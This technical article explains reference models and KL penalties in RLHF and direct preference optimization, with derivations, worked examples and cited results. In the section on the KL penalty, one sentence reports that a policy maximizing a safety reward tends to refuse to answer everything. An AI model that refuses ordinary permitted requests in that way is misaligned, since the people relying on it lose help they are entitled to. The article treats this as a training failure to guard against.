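# Reference models in direct preference optimization: implicit, replaced and absent

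## Preference pairs, reference models and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods use a reference model, a second language model that stays fixed during training and is usually a copy of the model from which training began. RLHF rewards the policy (the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) for good responses and subtracts a penalty when it moves away from the reference model. DPO has no separate penalty, but its loss, which is derived from the RLHF objective, compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. Some later methods, including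 SimPO and ORPO, don't use a reference model.

### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139 and a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Because these values are so extreme, preference methods nearly always work with ratios, either between two responses or between the probabilities that two models give to the same response.

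Training runs in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the pretrained base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with good responses, and preference training follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that later work took as its template. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and had labelers rank between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

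Their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a single pair is weak evidence that one response is better. The usual way to handle this noise is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a number, the reward $r$, and makes the chance that a labeler prefers one response to another depend on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

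Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of preference, so two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response with a lead of 1 is preferred 73% of the time and one with a lead of 2 is preferred 88% of the time. In RLHF, engineers fit a separate network, the reward model, so that this formula gives high probability to the choices the labelers made. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on reward differences. The formula also makes an assumption about people that doesn't always hold, since no assignment of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which labelers mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

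### The objective and its optimum

The last stage of RLHF trains the policy to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

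The full objective also averages over prompts. The second quantity is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of policy probability to reference probability over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence.

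Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the KL penalty the optimal policy puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. An imperfect reward makes the result worse. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety reward, where the policy that maximizes it tends to decline to answer everything. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the penalty to language models with human feedback, explain that it keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is still accurate. In their style experiments, they asked labelers only which continuation was happier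 or more vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: multiply each reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a proof of a few lines. Solve the formula for the reward, put the result into the objective, and everything collapses to

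$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior.

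$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a real language model. It disappears, though, on dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\times\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The odds between two responses equal their reference odds times the exponential of the reward difference over $\beta$. DPO's loss rests on this cancellation.

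A case with three possible responses shows the size of the effect.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At $\beta=1$ the unnormalized weights are 0.6, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.74$, which add up to 2.15. Response C has the highest reward but comes second because the reference model assigns it a probability of only 0.1. The odds formula compares C with A without needing the total. The reference odds of C against A are 1 to 6, and multiplying by $e^2\approx7.4$ makes them about 1.2 to 1. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier to about 55, which raises the odds to about 9 to 1.

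At $\beta=1$, a policy that stays at the reference has an objective value of 0.5 (its expected reward, with no penalty), and the optimal policy has a value of 0.77. A policy that always answers C receives the full reward of 2 but incurs a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.3$, so its value is −0.3, which is worse than not training at all. At $\beta=0.5$, the same policy has a value of 0.85, well above the reference and not far below the optimum of 1.06.

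Under the odds formula, responses with equal rewards keep exactly their reference odds, so the reference model still determines the odds between responses where the labelers expressed no preference. The less probable a response is under the reference model, the larger the reward it needs. To become as likely as a response that is a million times more probable under the reference model, it needs a reward about $13.8\,\beta$ higher.

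In practice, $\beta$ is often much smaller than in the example. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own samples and used $\beta=0.1$ for summarizing news articles. At the optimum, if one continuation's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds over the other are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. Training may not reach this optimum. On a simpler task with a known reward, where they could estimate the optimum, a significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of it.

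The formula also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a network of fixed size cannot do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the exact optimum is out of reach and $\beta$ is small, training tends toward policies that concentrate on a few high-reward outputs and lose most of the original variety. This prediction is qualitative, but it fits the arithmetic above, where a lower $\beta$ made the collapsed policy nearly as good as the optimum.

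### A penalty on the policy's own samples

The reverse KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses. Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it. The policy generates a response, both models compute its log-probability, and the program subtracts $\beta$ times the difference from the reward. If the policy starts to produce odd text that no labeler ever saw, that text appears in the next batch of samples, the reference model gives it a low probability, and the penalty rises. A comparison on a fixed list of responses would miss any new text that isn't on the list.

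The reverse KL divergence is much less sensitive to responses that the policy stops producing. If the policy in the example drops C entirely and keeps A and B in their old proportion, the reverse divergence is only about 0.1. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead, is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a milder form of this asymmetry in actual training runs, where raising $\beta$ shrank the reverse divergence drastically while the forward one fell much more slowly. The direction of the divergence does not necessarily determine how varied the outputs will be. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the direction changes the family of target distributions, and that the textbook intuition that reverse KL concentrates the policy on single modes while forward KL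 makes it cover them all does not carry over reliably.

How a program applies the estimate also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared several common arrangements. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding the same log-ratio to the loss and differentiating through it gives a gradient that averages to zero, so nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, even though the program loads a reference model and computes a KL term. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on mathematics problems in this second way, training became unstable at several of the values of $\beta$ tested.

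Online training draws new responses from the policy as it changes, while offline training uses a fixed set of responses. The last stage of RLHF is online in this sense even when the preference pairs behind the reward model are old, because the policy still generates the responses that the program scores and penalizes. Xiong and colleagues, however, call RLHF offline when the preference data are fixed. The original form of DPO is offline because it takes its responses from a fixed dataset of pairs.

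Old preference data can be a weakness even when the policy generates new samples during training. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on labels for the original model's responses with one they kept retraining on labels for the current policy's responses. Retraining made no difference on the style tasks. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the region where the reward model is accurate, and fresh labels extend that region.

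### Which model serves as the reference

The reference is usually the checkpoint from which preference training begins, which is usually an instruction-tuned model rather than the pretrained base model. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model. Where that model was unavailable, they made a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the dataset. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reference as the "strong, general model from the previous training stage".

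There are exceptions. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues measured the penalty from pretrained GPT-2, with only its sampling temperature changed. In one of Shah and colleagues' runs, the starting model was itself a pretrained base model. Repeating preference training in rounds also requires a choice between keeping the reference fixed and updating it. Xiong and colleagues kept the original starting model as the reference in every round of an iterative DPO, and they contrast this with concurrent work that replaced it each time with the policy from the previous round. If the reference is replaced, the policy can stay close to it in each round and still end up far from the original model.

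The difference between the starting model and the base model matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that during RLHF their models fell behind GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, even though a KL penalty kept the policy near the SFT model. They greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective that raised the probability of text from the pretraining data. The objective then tied the policy to both the SFT model and the pretraining distribution. A reference model can at best preserve what the starting model still has. If fine-tuning has damaged an ability or introduced a bad habit, the penalty pulls the policy toward the model with that flaw.

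Preference methods differ in whether and how they use a reference model and a KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, class standard RLHF as having an explicit KL penalty, which is computed during training on fresh samples from the policy. DPO's penalty is implicit. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the constraint enters through the reference model's place in the loss, which DPO evaluates only on the responses in its dataset. SimPO and ORPO have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, so whatever keeps their policies near the starting model has to come from the rest of the training.

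## How DPO builds the reference model into its loss

DPO uses the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective to merge RLHF's two stages, fitting a reward model and training the policy, into one.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The optimal policy is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

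The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

No reward model remains on the right-hand side. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those choices:

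$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, a score for a response computed from model probabilities alone. DPO uses it only in training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that generation uses the policy without the reference, so the response with the higher implicit reward of two can still be the less likely one under the policy.

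Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form of reward isn't restrictive. Rewards that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt have the same optimal policy, and each family of such rewards has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)=1$. The proof requires the reference model to give every response a positive probability.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, object that the derivation assumes the policy has already reached the optimum, which isn't guaranteed early in training. However, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that the policy is always the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit reward. At the first step, the policy equals the reference, so this reward is zero for every response, and the reference is the optimal policy for a reward of zero. Training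 changes the implicit reward, and DPO reaches the RLHF solution only if this reward comes to match the one that produced the preference labels.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

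(The paper's appendix prints the argument of the sigmoid with the opposite sign. The version in its main text, given here, is the correct one.)

Training moves against this gradient, so each pair pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal strength. The actual changes can differ because both log-probabilities depend on the same network parameters. The sigmoid weights each pair by how far the implicit reward misranks it. Its argument is $\beta$ times the amount by which the rejected response's log-ratio exceeds the preferred one's. The weight approaches 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is much higher than the preferred one's, and 0 when it is much lower.

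Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both implicit rewards are 0, the weight is one half and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Suppose training then brings the preferred response to −115 and the rejected one to −125. The implicit rewards are now 0.5 and −1.5, the weight has fallen to 0.12 and the loss to 0.13. If the two log-probabilities had moved by the same amounts in the opposite directions, the weight would have risen to 0.88.

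Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate. They tested unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with only a fixed coefficient on the second term. The resulting summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The researchers kept the method in their film review experiments but dropped it from summarization and dialogue because its output was mostly meaningless. They attribute the failure to the unconstrained lowering of the rejected response's probability. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, a loss with a fixed coefficient can keep pushing it down indefinitely.

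This experiment does not isolate the effect of the weight, because unlikelihood training has no reference model either. In DPO the reference appears in the gradient only inside the weight, so making the weight constant removes the reference as well. A loss can, however, drop the reference and keep the sigmoid. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested such a loss on an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, with $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the implicit reward. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, the starting model scored 7.6, the version without a reference 12.8 and DPO 16.3, each method at its best $\beta$. The version without a reference wrote answers about twice as long as DPO's, but its improvement over the starting model suggests that a shrinking weight can prevent the worst breakdown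 even without a reference, although this is one model on one benchmark. Without the reference, the best $\beta$ was 100, which makes the weight close to a step function. It is above 0.99 for a pair that the policy misranks by a log-probability margin of 0.05 and below 0.01 for a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin.

### One fixed number per pair

Write $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for the policy's margin on a pair, and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's. The four log-probabilities in the loss then reduce to

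$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference in parentheses the reference-corrected log-odds. The second term in that difference never changes during training, because the reference model is frozen and the pair is fixed. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it as a constant offset for each example. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, this offset is a single subtraction. A program could compute all the offsets and unload the reference model before training starts, without changing the training run.

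Most differences between reference models therefore have no effect on training. If a second reference gave both responses in every pair a million times less probability than the first, the offsets would be identical, and so would every update. The reference's probabilities for responses outside the dataset are never used. Where the offset is zero, the loss for that pair is the same as a loss with no reference. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) argues from this that training can leave out the reference when the reference assigns the two responses similar probabilities.

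The offset shifts the point at which the sigmoid flattens. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair's weight falls below 5% once the policy's margin is about 30 above the reference's. This happens at a policy margin of about 20 for the pair in the example, whose offset is −10, and about 40 for a pair with an offset of +10. The gradient pushes the policy in the same direction in both cases, and the reference only affects how long the push lasts.

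When the reference is a copy of the starting model, every pair starts with a weight of one half, whatever its offset. *Pre-DPO* (2025) deliberately changes this by training a policy with DPO or SimPO, then using it as the reference for a second DPO run that starts from the original model. Pairs on which the first run opened a wide margin now start with a weight above one half. The paper describes the reference as a "data weight adjuster", which fits its role in the gradient.

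Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried reference models other than the starting model. In one case they trained Tulu 2 7B with Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference. The two models split text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token, but DPO needs only each model's total log-probability for a whole response. Tulu scored 11.2, a small gain over the 10.5 it scored with the starting model as reference. With Mistral 7B Instruct as the reference, its best score was 7.9, below the 8.5 it scored before DPO.

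### Origin, offset and penalty

Researchers, including Liu and colleagues in their DPO survey, often refer to DPO's implicit KL constraint. Liu, Liu and Cohan write that "any deviations from the reference policy will be penalized". Such descriptions conflate three roles that a reference model can have.

DPO's implicit reward gets its form from the objective that the derivation starts with, which includes a KL penalty measured from the reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan show that the loss without a reference can be derived similarly, from an objective that adds $\beta$ times the policy's entropy to the reward. The reference also provides the offset in each pair's loss. DPO's loss contains no penalty term that grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, a KL penalty would be at its minimum of zero, but DPO's loss is 0.69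 per pair and falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference in the direction of the labels.

The three-response example from the previous section (reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C) shows the gap at $\beta=1$. Suppose labelers compare A and B many times and never see C. DPO's loss is then lowest when B is about 1.36 times as likely as A. Both the true optimum (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and a policy with probabilities (0.042, 0.058, 0.9) meet this condition. They have the same loss, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.3 and 1.8, respectively. In RLHF, the difference would show up in the next batch of samples.

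Disagreement among labelers limits a pair's margin. If labelers comparing the same two responses prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest at $\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Above that point, the minority's labels lower the margin more strongly than the majority's labels raise it. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) finds a related effect by expanding losses of this type around the reference. One term in the expansion is the squared distance between the policy's margin and the offset, which pulls the policy back. But this term is averaged over the responses in the dataset, and the paper gives an example in which gradient descent on it may fail to lower the KL divergence. With a single label per pair, the full DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin.

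### What β does

At the exact optimum, $\beta$ sets how far labels move a margin from its offset:

$$m_\theta=m_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 73% of labelers prefer a response, the log-odds are 1, so the margin moves by 10 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 100 at $\beta=0.01$. With an offset of −30 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal margin would be −20, and the rejected response would stay far more likely than the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that RLHF can also produce a policy that prefers the rejected response. In RLHF, multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged. This rescaling isn't possible in DPO, because the labels' log-odds fix the scale of the reward.

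*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) writes the optimum in terms of the data:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied, before normalization, by about 1,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about $10^{30}$ at $\beta=0.01$.

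A short training run doesn't reach the optimum, and $\beta$ has a different effect in the first steps. It appears in the gradient twice, as a factor in front and inside the weight. The weight starts at one half for any $\beta$, so the first gradient is proportional to $\beta$. Under plain gradient descent, a smaller $\beta$ would therefore move the policy less at first, the opposite of its effect on the optimum. However, Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each component of the gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels the factor in front. $\beta$ then acts mainly through the weight, which this table gives for a policy margin that has risen above the reference's by 0, 10 or 50.

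| Rise in margin | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.38 |

At $\beta=0.01$ the weight hardly changes over this range, so the update is close to an unweighted one. That may be why very small values are risky. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained on about 64,000 pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Mistral 7B did best at $\beta=0.01$, scoring 16.3 against 14.0 at 0.1, but its score fell to 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 7B did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. Smaller values also left more tokens with large changes in probability. Among frequent tokens, training lowered the probability of the end-of-response marker most, and the outputs grew longer. Rafailov and colleagues had used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.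 *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that with a large enough $\beta$, DPO and RLHF both reduce to a search near the starting policy.

### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies when both have unlimited preference data and optimize exactly, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the true optimum. Even under these conditions, they differ in the path they take and how fast they converge.

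DPO assumes that labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, as when the choices form a cycle, the implicit reward can only approximate them.

The comparisons must also cover the responses that the policy could produce. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the odds of A against C, but a response that appears in no pair can take any probability, as C did above. With finite data, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) finds that DPO's error bound depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class. A cautious form of offline RLHF, which lowers its reward estimates where data are scarce, needs coverage only of the policy its result is compared with. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) likewise assumes global coverage for its DPO guarantee. The proofs rely on these conditions, but a particular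 run may do well without them.

A third condition is that the policy can represent the optimum. If it can't, the two methods produce different approximations, because DPO fits the margins of the pairs in its dataset, while RLHF balances reward against divergence on the policy's own samples. Finally, training has to reach the minimum of the loss, and a short run with a small learning rate may stop well before it.

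Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimizes the KL-penalized objective on a task with a known reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and used a sentiment classifier's scores to form six pairs per opening. They then measured the true reward and the KL divergence throughout 22 training runs of several methods. At every level of divergence, DPO had a higher reward than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. So on this task, PPO lost more reward through incomplete optimization than DPO lost through its approximations. The pairs came from the reference model's own samples, which helped with coverage. The labels always followed the classifier's ranking, without the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes,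 so DPO's success didn't depend on that assumption holding exactly.

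## Why the implicit constraint does not bound divergence

Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.4 to a preferred response, 0.4 to a rejected response, and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no preference pair. The table compares the reference model with two possible policies. Divergences are in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | Reverse KL |
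|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.39 |

Both policies make the preferred response three times as likely as the rejected one, so their DPO losses are equal at every $\beta$, even though policy 2 rarely produces either response the labelers saw.

A policy that always gave the unseen response would have a divergence of $\log 5\approx1.61$, the maximum in this example. The maximum rises as the unseen response becomes less likely under the reference, and for a real language model it has in effect no limit. It is 13.8 nats if the reference probability is one in a million, and about 138 nats if it is $10^{-60}$, which is ordinary for a response of 200 tokens.

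The loss doesn't determine which of the two policies training will reach. If every response had its own adjustable score, and its probability were proportional to the exponential of that score, the outcome would be predictable. DPO's gradient would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Starting from the reference, the policy would reach odds of 3 to 1 at about (0.62, 0.21, 0.18), close to policy 1. But a language model's responses share parameters, and an update that makes one response less likely can raise the probability of text that nobody compared. Where the probability goes then depends on the network and on which responses the data cover.

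### Coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this dependence with two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that no policy in the class gives any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given reverse KL divergence of the reference. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a true reward with a finite range, and pairs sampled from the reference model.

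They also assume that DPO has learned well, meaning that its implicit reward, adjusted by a constant for each prompt, matches the true reward with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference model's responses. This assumption favors DPO, since real preference pairs determine rewards only up to such a constant. Earlier counterexamples needed arbitrarily large reward errors.

Their construction has three responses, and the reference gives the third a probability of zero. If the implicit rewards of the first two responses are each $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ lower than under the optimal policy, the error is exactly $\varepsilon$, which the assumption allows. This multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response gets the probability they lose. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the rewards are off by only 0.01, but the third response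 gets almost 10% of the probability. Because its reference probability is zero, the reverse KL divergence is infinite and the KL-penalized objective is minus infinity.

A language model's output layer never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence is infinite only in the idealized case, but the problem remains. If the third response has a reference probability of $10^{-60}$, the same policy has a divergence of about 13 nats. Its implicit reward for that response is about 13.6, perhaps ten times any true reward. Accuracy on the data distribution is averaged over the reference model's responses, so this error has a weight of only $10^{-60}$, but the policy's own responses come from a different distribution.

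Song and colleagues also prove that global coverage is sufficient, in which case DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound is of little use for language models because $C$ can be so large. If the class contains a policy that always gives one particular response whose reference probability is $10^{-60}$, $C$ is at least $10^{60}$.

The forward KL divergence can also be large. In another of their constructions, DPO overestimates the reward of one rare response. With a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, an overestimate of 10, $\beta=0.1$ and all true rewards at zero, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But the policy gives that response nearly always, and the forward divergence is about 91 nats.

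RLHF would also fail on the first construction if its reward model could assign the third response an infinite reward. In practice, engineers clip or normalize the rewards, but DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. When rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal RLHF policy has a reverse KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, and local coverage is then enough for a performance guarantee.

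The RLHF guarantee also leaves a lot of room for divergence. For $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues note that a policy within the limit can still give some responses exponentially more probability than the reference does. Local coverage is therefore a further assumption about the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep it as a separate assumption in a newer analysis of a method that estimates reverse KL on the policy's own responses. They consider only policies that give positive probability to the same set of responses, so their argument for controlling the divergence doesn't depend on a reference probability of zero.

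Moving probability to unseen responses is sometimes right, because a network can generalize. Suppose two numerical features describe each response: (1, 0) for the first, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third, which is unseen. If the reward is 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print these weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.) Comparisons of the first two responses show a gap of 4.5, and any reward that is linear in the features must have the same gap between the second and the third. From a uniform reference at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the third response 99% of the time. The second response, which labelers mostly preferred, correctly falls from 33% to 1%.

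Song and colleagues simulated both cases. In the first, they used 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 pairs drawn from half of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was in no pair, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. In the second, they used 500 responses and no features, with pairs that again covered half of the responses. The average probability of the unseen responses rose here too, although the data contained no information about their quality, and the loss can't be used to tell this result from good generalization.

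### A KL term on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) as a remedy. It keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds $\lambda$ times the reverse KL divergence, estimated on responses that the policy generates during training. These responses need no labels. In the opening example, the added term would be about 13 times as large for policy 2 as for policy 1.

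The first test of HyPO was on summarizing Reddit posts, with two Pythia models, one epoch of training and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token. With $\lambda$ at only 0.0001, the added term lowered the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, without lowering quality as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers trained the larger model for five epochs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, which they take as a sign that their theory may not explain everything that online training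 adds.

In a second test they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a general chat dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the average fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO and to 8.09 with HyPO. These results are harder to interpret, because HyPO also had a length penalty in this test and DPO did not. HyPO was also slower to train because it has to generate responses. One epoch took 18 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with three hours for DPO.

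### An infinite target from a single label

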